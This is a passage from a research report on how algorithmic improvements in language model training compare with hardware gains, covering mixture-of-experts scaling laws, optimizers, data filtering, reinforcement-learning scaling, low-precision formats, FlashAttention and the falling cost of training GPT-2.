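Here N is the number of active parameters and E is the number of experts. The final version also includes a correction for very small and very large E. The benefit of more experts depends on b + c log N. For the best routing method, b is −0.108 and c is 0.009, so the benefit shrinks as N rises and disappears at around 10^12 active parameters. Clark and colleagues give the exact figure as 937 billion, compared with 85 billion and 83 billion for the other two methods.

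Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, came to the opposite conclusion. They ran more than 100 experiments on models with 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters, varying the size of the experts and the amount of training data, from 16 to 130 billion tokens. Splitting each expert into eight smaller ones, and using eight for each token instead of one, leaves the number of active parameters unchanged but gives the router more combinations to choose from. According to their fitted curves, a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute. Beyond 10^25 FLOP, the advantage grows to more than 40 times.

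Krajewski and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the fixed 130 billion training tokens. A model with 937 billion active parameters would get only 0.14 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 under the Chinchilla rule. They argue that mixture-of-experts models need longer training to perform as well as dense models, so dense models do better when both are badly undertrained. Clark and colleagues had warned that their numbers held only for 130 billion tokens and that the cut-off would probably rise with more data.

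This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. The formulas that Krajewski and colleagues fitted are

L = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1/G^0.58)/N^0.115 + 30.8/D^0.147 (mixture-of-experts)

L = 0.47 + 16.3/N^0.126 + 26.7/D^0.127 (dense)

where N is now the total number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and G is the number of pieces into which each expert is split. With D fixed at 130 billion and a model of unlimited size, the loss would be about 1.19 for mixture-of-experts and 1.51 for the dense model. So even in the extreme case of undertraining at that amount of data, their own formulas do not let the dense model overtake.

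Other differences must also contribute. Clark and colleagues used only full-sized experts, which Krajewski and colleagues found are almost never the best choice. Clark's cut-offs also varied elevenfold depending on the routing method. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) attributes the revised view to both varying the amount of data and using smaller experts. It adds that the benefits vary widely between tasks, which a comparison of losses does not capture.

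Krajewski and colleagues project that the gain will grow slowly with scale. It doubles over five orders of magnitude of training compute, so it is proportional to about C^0.06. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the gain rises by about 10% a year. Their fitted exponents also imply slow growth. If developers divide compute optimally between model size and data, the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.065) for mixture-of-experts and C^(−0.063) for dense models, ignoring the compute used for routing. That difference would raise the gain by only about a quarter over five orders of magnitude. The rest of the doubling probably comes from the finer experts that larger models can use. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) also considers when adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law rather than the exponents.

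For *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They measured the compute-equivalent gain over a dense model, which they call "efficiency leverage". They also found that the gain grows with scale, rising as a power law in training compute. It was larger when each token used a smaller fraction of the experts. For a model that activates 3.1% of its experts, they predicted a gain of more than 7× at 10^22 FLOP.

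A test of the prediction compared a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, to a dense model with 6.1 billion, both trained on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about one-seventh of the compute. This supports the predicted size of the gain at one scale, but a single pair of models cannot show that the gain grows with scale.

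The size of the gain from mixture-of-experts is uncertain. Tian and colleagues expect 7× at 10^22 FLOP, while Krajewski and colleagues expect 20× at a hundredth of that compute. Different designs and baselines could explain the gap. By the usual rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token, none of Krajewski's mixture-of-experts runs used much more than 10^20 FLOP, so the 40× figure is extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. Both estimates are far above the constant 2× that Gundlach and colleagues allowed for this design.

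### Small changes to the Transformer

Sanderson and colleagues sorted improvements into two groups before testing them. They expected "compute-independent" changes to help at every scale and "compute-dependent" ones to help mainly in large runs. They then trained two sizes of nanoGPT, a compact open-source version of OpenAI's GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

Each run lasted 50,000 steps, and the target was the unmodified model's final loss. If a modified model reached the target in 25,000 steps, its gain was 2×. If it never reached the target, Sanderson and colleagues compared how long the two models took to reach the modified model's best loss.

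| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal numbers | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary embeddings, a way of encoding each token's position | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run the attention calculation | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| These three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention, which shares some attention components | 0.67× | 0.93× |
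| Sparse attention, which looks at only some earlier tokens | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Sanderson and colleagues had classed the first three changes as compute-independent. All three helped the small model, with a combined gain of about 3.5×, so they do not need large amounts of compute to be useful. But the gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so on this evidence it does depend on scale. A forecaster who applied the 3.5× figure to a large model would overestimate the value of these changes.

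Multi-query and sparse attention harmed the small model and came close to the baseline in the larger one. However, the gains reported for the larger model are hard to reconcile with the losses in the same results. The unmodified model's lowest loss was 3.542, while multi-query attention reached 3.535 and sparse attention 3.418. Both must therefore have reached the target within 50,000 steps, so by the definition above their gains should be at least 1×. If the losses are correct, sparse attention clearly improved the larger model.

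Two model sizes this close together are not enough to establish a trend. Sanderson and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts, but classed it as compute-dependent based on earlier work. They also noticed that their compute-dependent examples all seemed to change the attention mechanism, though they cautioned that this might be a coincidence. Mixture-of-experts does not fit that pattern well, because experts normally replace the feed-forward layers and leave attention unchanged.

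### Optimizers

AdamW has long been the usual optimizer (the rule for updating parameters) for language models. The inventors of several newer optimizers have claimed that theirs train models up to twice as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compares ten of these alternatives with AdamW under equal conditions.

The study used four model sizes, from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, and one to eight times the data that the Chinchilla rule recommends. Training runs therefore ranged from roughly 2 × 10^18 to 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP. For each optimizer, the study searched for good settings at the smaller sizes and used the trend to choose settings for the largest. It measured the speedup as the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number the other optimizer needs.

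Much of the claimed advantage of alternative optimizers over AdamW came from poorly tuned baselines. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast. Compared with well-tuned AdamW, the alternatives were at most 1.4× faster, with the largest speedup in the smallest models. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best speedup was about 1.1×, with no improvement on standard tests of ability. The leading optimizers also do up to 10% more computation per step, which could cancel most of the benefit of training on 1.1× fewer tokens.

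Wen and colleagues fitted scaling laws to AdamW and to Muon, one of the best newer optimizers. Their extrapolation predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the Chinchilla amount of data. However, at least one developer of very large models, the maker of Kimi K2, has adopted a variant of Muon.

The speedup shrinks with model size but grows with the amount of data per parameter, so training compute alone does not determine it. Training a model with 130 million parameters on 16 times the Chinchilla amount of data takes about the same compute as training one with 520 million parameters on the Chinchilla amount, roughly 3 × 10^19 FLOP. Muon was the best optimizer with the Chinchilla amount of data, but the optimizer Soap and a variant of AdamW both beat it in the smaller model with 16 times as much. Even a CEG function f(C) therefore cannot fully describe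 an optimizer's gain, which also depends on how a developer divides C between parameters and data.

The study also found that comparing optimizers partway through a run can mislead, because their loss curves may cross several times as the learning rate falls towards the end of training. Sanderson and colleagues counted the steps until a model first reached its target, so some of their measurements may have this problem.

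### Training data

Better data may account for more of the measured progress than better models do. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 post, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author paired one public model recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with one public dataset from each year. They trained the combinations from scratch with budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. Comparing losses across different datasets would have been unfair, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

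At 10^19 FLOP, moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and moving from the 2019 model recipe (GPT-2) to the 2025 one (OLMo 2) cut it 3.7-fold. The post describes the two gains as mostly independent. Across all 49 combinations of dataset and recipe at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, a formula that adds an effect for the dataset to an effect for the recipe explains 88% of the variation in scores. The rest comes from random noise and from interactions between dataset and recipe, which are hard to tell apart because each combination had only one training run.

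Effects that add in test scores need not multiply in compute. The separate gains of 12× and 3.7× would multiply to a joint gain of about 44× if the score of every combination of recipe and dataset rose by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute. But the post also directly compared the 2019 recipe and dataset with the 2025 recipe and dataset, and found a joint gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, with a range of roughly 11× to 20×. Multiplying the separate gains overestimates the joint gain about threefold, so the claim of independence is weaker for forecasts of effective compute than the 88% figure implies.

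The post also warns that its results may not hold for larger models. Carefully chosen text helps a small model, which has little capacity, but a large model may learn more from a bigger, messier collection. The Pile, one of the datasets in the experiment, did much worse than the 2019 dataset, but Patel and his co-author expect the Pile to outperform it in larger runs because the 2019 dataset has only about 9 billion tokens. They think model improvements may be more valuable at scale than the 3.7× figure suggests, since many of them made very large training runs stable or affordable.

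Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested the point about messy data directly. They compared random samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with filtered versions of the same samples. One filter kept only English text, which was 28% of the total, and the strictest pipeline kept 2.1%. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, and the samples contained 670 million to 10 billion tokens. Because the samples were limited, longer training meant more full passes, called epochs, through the same text.

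The unfiltered sample went from giving the worst results to giving the best as compute increased. In the tests on the smallest sample, unfiltered text beat all five filters only when models had at least 330 million parameters and trained for long enough. With the smallest model, which had 15 million parameters, unfiltered text showed no sign of overtaking most of the filters. Large models even benefited from added documents whose words were in random order. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large network can handle bad text in components that do not interfere with what it learns from good text, while a small network has no room to do so.

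Once training on unfiltered text gives better results, filtering no longer has a compute-equivalent gain, because a model trained repeatedly on a small filtered dataset stops improving before it matches the unfiltered result.

The point at which unfiltered text becomes better than filtered text depends on the size of the dataset as well as on compute. For a model with 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook its filtered version, RefinedWeb, after about one epoch with 670 million tokens, three with 2 billion and ten with 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extend this trend to a full archive of 240 trillion tokens and estimate that unfiltered text would become the better choice at around 10^30 FLOP. They put the largest current training runs at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and cite a forecast of 10^29 by 2030.

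So filters should still help the largest models today, though perhaps by less than they help small ones. The crossover point is very uncertain because the projection extends more than nine orders of magnitude beyond the roughly 6 × 10^20 FLOP needed to train a 1-billion-parameter model for ten epochs on 10 billion tokens. Mohri and colleagues also left out synthetic data and tested only dense models. The 12-fold gain from data in Patel's experiments comes from the range where filtering helps most, so it may not apply to frontier models.

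The evidence on pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, can be sorted by direction:

| Improvement | What the experiments covered | Change in the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts, with data growing alongside the model | Runs up to about 10^20 FLOP | Grows, from 20× to a projected 40× at 10^25 FLOP |
| Mixture-of-experts, with data fixed | 130 billion tokens at every size | Shrinks, and vanishes at a projected 83 to 937 billion active parameters |
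| Multi-query and sparse attention | 50 and 110 million parameters | Grows, from a loss of efficiency to about neutral |
| Layer normalisation and rotary embeddings | 50 and 110 million parameters | Shrinks, from about 1.9× to 1.4× |
| New optimizers, as models grow | 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters | Shrinks, from 1.4× to 1.1× |
| New optimizers, as data per parameter grows | 1 to 16 times the Chinchilla amount | Grows |
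| Data filters | Samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens | Shrinks, then becomes a loss |

None of these gains is constant across scales. The best candidates for a constant gain are still the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested in small Transformers, with less than 10^18 FLOP. Small experiments probably understate the value of mixture-of-experts and overstate the value of new optimizers and filters, so a forecaster can't correct for their bias with a single adjustment.

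### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers train a model further in a stage called post-training. Much of this is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) studies how the results of reinforcement learning improve with compute, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip). Most of the experiments used one model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers.

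Power laws suit the share of problems solved less well than they suit loss, because nobody can solve more than 100%. Khatri and colleagues instead fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves, R₀ is that share before reinforcement learning, and R_max is the limit R approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible improvement, and B sets how steep the curve is.

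Doing the final layer's calculations at higher precision raised the performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. It reduced small numerical differences between the software that generated answers and the software that trained the model, which had been distorting the learning signal. A different loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise, also raised the ceiling considerably. Other choices, such as the order of the training problems and the way rewards are rescaled, mainly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling. Some methods that looked better with little compute turned out worse with more.

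Raising the ceiling gives a compute-equivalent gain that grows without limit as compute increases. For example, suppose an old method has a ceiling of 0.52 and a new one has a ceiling of 0.61, and both start from zero with B = 1 and the same C_mid. If the old method uses C_mid, the new one matches it with about 1.3 times less compute. The gain rises to 2.9× at ten times C_mid and about 18× at a hundred times, and the old method cannot reach 0.55 with any amount of compute.

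Changes in steepness do not give a constant gain either. With equal ceilings and starting points, the formula gives

f(C) = (C/C_mid)^(1 − B_old/B_new)

A method with a steeper curve performs worse than the old method below the midpoint, C_mid, and has a growing advantage above it. Two methods with the same ceiling can therefore change rank as compute grows. Only a change in C_mid alone is scale-invariant.

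The gain also depends on the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that covers Khatri's later results, reports that a larger mixture-of-experts model matched the 8-billion-parameter one with one-sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Spending more on pretraining can thus make reinforcement learning more efficient, and a single multiplier for algorithms would not capture this interaction.

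It is unclear how far these curves can be extrapolated. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted its performance up to 100,000, a twofold extrapolation. For a larger model, they extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found predictions reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. Yet Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement-learning compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, so forecasting a single new generation can require extrapolating much further than these tests did.

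It is also hard to tell from the runs that most researchers can afford whether performance will level off or keep rising. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* notes that the plateau usually appears only very late in training. A formula with no upper limit, in which performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, fitted its data about as well as the S-shaped curve. The two formulas' predictions are similar for slightly longer runs but very different for runs a hundred times longer.

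These studies do not provide a compute-equivalent gain for post-training as a whole that forecasters could add to A. They do not show how the benefit of a better reinforcement-learning method changes across many sizes of base model, or how much pretraining compute a given amount of reinforcement learning can replace. Most of the detailed comparisons use a single model size and problems with checkable answers, and the methods that work best there might rank differently on long tasks where success is harder to judge.

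## How algorithms and hardware adapt to each other

The cost of a FLOP depends on how well an algorithm suits the chip it runs on. The compute-equivalent gains in the last two sections don't account for this, because they compare algorithms by the number of FLOP they use. Some of the most valuable recent improvements save time and money without saving any FLOP, and some work only on one generation of chips. A forecaster can count these as better hardware (H), better algorithms (A), both or neither.

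### Why a FLOP has no fixed price

A chip's peak speed is the rate at which its arithmetic circuits work when they never have to wait. Usually they do have to wait, because the numbers they need are still on their way from memory or from another chip. As a rough rule,

time ≥ max(F/P, M/B, X/L)

where F is the number of FLOP and P is the peak speed, M is the number of bytes that move to and from memory and B is the memory bandwidth, and X is the number of bytes exchanged with other chips and L is the speed of the links between them. The largest of the three ratios sets the pace.

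Nvidia's specifications show how unevenly these limits have moved:

| Chip | Peak speed, 16-bit (trillion FLOP per second) | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes per second) | Links to nearby chips (billion bytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 | – | – | 0.9 | 300 |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | – | – | 2.0 | 600 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 1,979 | – | 3.35 | 900 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 8 | 1,800 |

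The columns for 8-bit and 4-bit speed cover floating-point formats only. From the V100 to the B200, 16-bit speed rose 18-fold, memory bandwidth about 9-fold and link speed 6-fold. Programs limited by memory bandwidth therefore gained about half as much as programs limited by arithmetic speed. To keep an H100 busy, a program has to do about 295 operations for every byte it moves to or from memory. Multiplying large matrices, which makes up most of the arithmetic in training, easily meets that ratio, but many of the steps between these multiplications do not.

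Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. In its 2022 paper on the PaLM model, Google reported utilisation of 21% for GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on V100s, and 46% for PaLM, which Google trained on its own TPU v4 chips. Meta reported 38% to 43% for the largest Llama 3 model on H100s.

Even this number depends on which peak speed is used for comparison. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives the model's training compute as about 250 billion FLOP per token. DeepSeek's earlier technical report gives 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.66 million chip-hours for pretraining. Together, these figures imply about 386 trillion FLOP per second for each chip, or 39% of the 16-bit peak. But DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, so it would be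 equally valid to report 20% of the 8-bit peak.

### Number formats

Shorter numbers take up less memory, and the circuits that multiply them are smaller, so more of these circuits fit on a chip. In the table above, peak speed doubles each time the number of bits halves. In Epoch AI's hardware data, specialised circuits for 16-bit numbers are on average about 10 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and those for 8-bit integers are about 12 times as fast. Epoch credits the new number formats with roughly half of the growth in chip performance since these circuits appeared.

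The measured growth rate of hardware speed depends on the number format used. Between the V100 and the B200, 16-bit speed grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year. Speed in each chip's fastest floating-point format grew 72-fold over the same period, or by a factor of about 1.8 a year.

The extra speed is useful only if training still works. An 8-bit number has at most 256 possible values, so without precautions small quantities round to zero and large ones exceed the range. Developers multiply groups of numbers by scale factors to fit them into the range, and they keep the most sensitive parts of the network in a longer format. Developing these methods is algorithmic research, and 8-bit circuits would be useless for training without it. The methods, in turn, would only slow training down on chips that lack those circuits.

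Full training runs gain much less than the doubling because the shorter format does not speed up every step. PyTorch, the project behind a widely used machine-learning library, compared two otherwise similar runs of 2,500 steps. The 8-bit run took 24 hours and the 16-bit run took 31 hours and 19 minutes, a speedup of 1.3×, with almost the same final loss. The engineer Lockwood, in *low precision training*, cites an Nvidia estimate of a 38% speedup for DeepSeek-R1.

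The gain can shrink further when quality counts as well as speed. Nanochat is Andrej Karpathy's small open-source program for training language models. Mintlify's *fp8 training*, a guide to the program, claims that 8-bit arithmetic speeds up training by 30% to 40%. But when Karpathy adopted it in February 2026, the time needed to match GPT-2 fell by only 4.3%. The model learns slightly less from each 8-bit step than from a 16-bit step. Karpathy also changed the model's size in the same update, so the 4.3% doesn't measure the effect of 8-bit arithmetic alone.

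Kumar and colleagues tried to build this loss of quality into scaling laws in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024). They trained more than 465 models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, and found that low precision acts as if it removed parameters. In simplified form,

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−b/γ))

where N is the number of parameters, b is the number of bits and γ is a fitted constant. With many bits the bracket is close to 1, and with few bits the model behaves like a smaller one. Their formula put the best precision for training at about 7 to 8 bits, which would have left little to gain from 4-bit chips.

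A year later, Nvidia's researchers used even lower precision. They trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in a 4-bit format called NVFP4, and it scored 62.58% on a broad knowledge test, against 62.62% for an 8-bit version. In 2026 Nvidia released a much larger model, Nemotron 3 Super, pretrained in the same format. The penalty for lower precision clearly depends on the training method, and better methods moved the optimal precision, but these results do not refute the idea that precision acts like model size.

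The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% above the 8-bit model's for most of training, and about 1.5% above it near the end. Under the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for Chinchilla, using different models and data, a 1.5% gap at that scale is roughly equivalent to a factor of 2 in training compute, which is also how much the 4-bit circuits increase peak speed. So 4-bit training could look like a large gain when measured by test scores but no gain when measured by loss.

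The layout of a number format matters too. NVFP4 gives every 16 values their own scale factor, while MXFP4, an industry standard, shares one among 32. Nvidia's researchers found that a model trained in MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match one trained in NVFP4. Measured in FLOP, NVFP4 therefore has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.36 over MXFP4. A study that compared the two runs would record this gain as an algorithmic improvement, even though it comes from a format that Nvidia designed into its chips.

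When a gain depends on both hardware and algorithms, a forecaster can count it twice or miss it entirely. Suppose that a new chip does 4-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 8-bit, and that researchers then learn to train in 4 bits with no loss of quality. Training becomes at most twice as fast. A forecaster who measures H by each chip's fastest format counts a gain of 2×. If the same forecaster measures A by comparing training times, the new method adds another factor of 2, and the product is 4×. A forecaster who measures H by 16-bit speed and A in FLOP counts no gain, because the method uses as many operations as before. FLOP counts generally ignore the format. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which sets out the rules for its database of models, even uses integer operations in place of FLOP for some older models.

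A consistent convention would remove the double counting, but it would not make the trend safe to extrapolate. A 4-bit number can be halved in length only twice, to 2 bits and then to 1. If half of the past growth in chip speed came from shorter numbers, continuing that growth for twenty years would require more halvings than remain.

### Memory traffic and FlashAttention

Attention compares each token with every earlier token, so a passage of several thousand tokens gives a table with millions of entries. The usual method wrote this table to the chip's main memory, read it back to turn the entries into weights, wrote the weights, and read them again to combine the tokens. In 2022 Dao and colleagues introduced FlashAttention, which splits the table into blocks small enough for the fast memory next to the arithmetic circuits. It keeps running totals across the blocks, so it never stores the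 whole table, and its result matches the usual method's apart from rounding.

In a test by Dao and colleagues of one GPT-2 model on an A100, FlashAttention reduced memory traffic from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, compared with the standard attention method. It used 13% more FLOP because it recalculates some values instead of storing them.

FlashAttention made attention almost six times as fast while slightly increasing the FLOP it used. This explains why Sanderson and colleagues, who counted training steps, found a gain of only 1.06× or less. The improvement shows up as higher utilisation. A forecaster who defines H as the FLOP that a dollar actually delivers will credit it to hardware, although programmers produced it on an existing chip, while a forecaster who defines H by peak speed will miss it entirely.

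Each new chip also undoes some of this work. The next table gives the share of peak 16-bit speed that successive versions of the routine reached, according to their developers:

| Routine | Chip | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | A100 | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-2 | A100 | 50–73% |
| FlashAttention-2 | H100 | 35% |
| FlashAttention-3 | H100 | up to 85% |
| FlashAttention-4 | B200 | up to about 71% |

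The H100 has 3.2 times the peak speed of the A100, but with FlashAttention-2 it ran attention only about 1.5 times as fast as the best A100 result. FlashAttention-3 then made attention on the H100 another 2.4 times as fast by having the chip move data and do arithmetic at the same time, a capability earlier versions had not used. The measured benefit of the new chip would therefore have been 1.5× in its first year and about 3.7× after FlashAttention-3.

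The bottleneck moved again with Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, which includes the B200. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Nvidia doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but improved other parts of the chip less, including the units that calculate exponentials. Attention needs an exponential for every entry in its table, so these units now limit its speed. FlashAttention-4 works around them by approximating the exponential with polynomials. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports an average speedup of 7.3% over FlashAttention-4 on the same chip, though one common case became 1.5% slower.

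Memory also limits models after training. To avoid repeating work, a model stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation. For Llama 3.1 405B, Zhao and colleagues put this at 516 kilobytes per token, so a text of 100,000 tokens needs about 52 gigabytes, most of the memory of an H100. DeepSeek-V3 compresses these results to 70 kilobytes per token, or 7 gigabytes for the same text. The money this saves depends on how scarce memory is on the chip, which a FLOP count doesn't measure.

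Utilisation has a ceiling of 100%, unlike the other factors in the product. A developer who trains at 40% of peak speed can gain at most 2.5× from better use of the same chips, however quickly utilisation has improved in the past.

### Links between chips

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel to their experts and the results have to travel back. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much this limits the speed at which the model can write text. Each chip handles 32 tokens at a time, and each token goes to nine experts. A token consists of about 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back. Over a network that carries 50 billion bytes per second, the transfers take

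(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 / (50 × 10^9) ≈ 121 microseconds

The chips alternate between two batches, computing on one while transferring data for the other, which doubles the time per layer to 242 microseconds. Over 61 layers, this takes 14.8 milliseconds per token, or about 67 tokens per second. The same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens per second for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet in which 72 chips share links of 900 billion bytes per second.

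This is an 18-fold difference in speed for the same model with the same number of FLOP, although Zhao and colleagues stress that both speeds are theoretical limits that real systems fall short of. The chips in the NVL72 have only about two and a half times the arithmetic speed of an H100, so for a model of this design the links between chips matter more than arithmetic speed.

DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market under American export rules. It does arithmetic as fast as the H100, but its links to the other chips in a server run at 400 billion bytes per second instead of 900. Connections between servers are slower still. According to DeepSeek's technical report, its engineers designed the model around these slower links. Each token may use experts on at most four servers, so it crosses the slow network no more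 than four times and then spreads over the faster links inside each server. The engineers also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data.

Restricting where tokens can go gives the router fewer choices, so the model can learn no better per FLOP than it would without the restriction. By the definition of A from the first section, the restriction has a gain of 1 or slightly less. On the H800, it saves enough waiting time to be worthwhile. It would save much less on a system like the NVL72, where many more chips share fast links.

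### The hardware lottery

If algorithms do better on machines that suit them, the available machines also influence which algorithms researchers pursue. Sara Hooker, then at Google, called this the hardware lottery in a 2020 essay of that name. An idea wins when it succeeds because it fits the hardware and software of its time rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had worked out most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time handled one instruction after another and were poor at the parallel arithmetic that large networks need. The methods spread only after researchers began running them on graphics chips, which were designed for video games. Hooker recounts that a 2012 project needed 16,000 conventional processor cores to learn to recognise cats in images, while a year later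 another team did the same with two such cores and four graphics chips.

The Transformer's success over the LSTM partly fits this account, because processing many tokens at once suits graphics chips. But luck with hardware isn't the full explanation, since the Transformer was also more efficient when Gundlach and colleagues compared the two in FLOP. A comparison in dollars would have shown a larger gain, and how much larger would have depended on the chip.

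In 2023, Mince, Hooker and colleagues measured how easily machine-learning software moves between chips by running functions from popular libraries on Nvidia's graphics chips and Google's TPUs. On the TPUs, 44% of the PyTorch functions failed partly or completely, and those that worked were nearly always slower. JAX, which Google developed with TPUs in mind, did much better, and most of its functions ran faster on the TPUs. A researcher whose idea depended on a function that failed would have struggled to test it on a TPU.

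One could reply that Transformers now run well on chips from several makers. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Amazon and AMD sell their own accelerators. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Anthropic uses several kinds of chip, though he also recalls that the company has reported bugs that he describes as affecting only its TPU deployments. The 2023 measurements are old for this field, and a large company can pay engineers to fill the gaps recorded then. If every maker's chips suit the Transformer, an improvement to it should help about as much on all of them, and a forecaster could treat the gain as independent of hardware.

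That is a good reason to expect small errors as long as developers keep improving the same basic design, but it is weak evidence about the designs that lost. Chip makers support Transformers because their customers train Transformers, so a rival design would start on hardware built for Transformers. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI methods change within months while chips take years to develop, and that designers optimise new chips for today's models. A new method that needed a different kind of chip would have a low A in present tests, and its A would jump when suitable chips arrived.

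Code does not always carry over fully, even between Nvidia's own chips. *MpFA* (2026) reports that code written for the consumer version of Blackwell cannot fully exploit the data-centre version, because the two feed numbers to their arithmetic circuits differently. According to Mintlify's *flash attention*, nanochat uses FlashAttention-3 on the H100 but falls back on a generic routine on Blackwell chips. Moving nanochat to the newer chip therefore raises the peak speed but loses the specialised code.

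### The falling cost of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019. According to a post by Karpathy that Willison (2026) quotes, this took 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. In January 2026 Karpathy used nanochat to train a model with a slightly higher average score over 22 tests. This took 3.04 hours on eight H100s, at $24 an hour for all eight, or about $73. He calls this a 600-fold reduction in cost over seven years, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

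To see where the saving came from, one can write the cost as

cost = F × p / (P × u)

where F is the number of FLOP, p is the rental price of a processor per unit of time, P is its peak speed and u is the utilisation. For the 2026 run all four are known. A guide to the project's leaderboard on Mintlify gives 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP in 10,949 seconds, which is 494 trillion FLOP per second for each H100, or 50% of the 16-bit peak.

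The 2019 run is harder to reconstruct because OpenAI did not publish the number of FLOP and accounts of the hardware differ. Epoch AI estimates about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, assuming that OpenAI made 20 passes through roughly 11 billion tokens of text. *Nanochat*, a guide by programmerraja, lists 256 TPUs. A commenter in *Ask HN*, a 2019 discussion started by sharemywin, gave the same number before correcting it to 32. Both numbers probably refer to the same machines, because Google rented out the TPU v3 in boards of four chips with two cores each, so 32 boards contain 256 cores. A board rented for $8 an hour, and each chip had a peak speed of 123 trillion FLOP per second.

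The table splits the saving under three sets of assumptions about 2019. The split is this report's own calculation from Karpathy's prices and times and Epoch's estimate, and it does not appear in those sources.

| Assumptions about the 2019 run | Fewer FLOP | More peak speed per dollar | Higher utilisation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 passes through the text, 32 boards | 44× | 5.4× | 2.5× | 590× |
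| 10 passes, 32 boards | 22× | 5.4× | 5.0× | 590× |
| 20 passes, 32 single chips | 44× | 21× | 0.6× | 590× |

The factors have to multiply to the observed saving, so an error in one is offset by an error in another, and the total doesn't reveal either. The last row can be ruled out with some confidence, since it implies that OpenAI achieved 81% utilisation in 2019, far more than any of the large training runs above. The first two rows are about equally plausible. Whether a factor of 2 belongs to algorithms or to utilisation depends on how many passes OpenAI made, which nobody outside the company knows.

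On the first set of assumptions, and measured in logarithms, using fewer FLOP accounts for 59% of the saving, cheaper peak speed for 26% and utilisation for 14%. Only the price of peak speed is a fairly clean measure of hardware, and it still depends on which prices one uses. Companies' internal costs can differ greatly from public prices, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*. Karpathy's run would have cost about $20 on discounted spare capacity, which would raise the saving from 600-fold to more than 2,000-fold.

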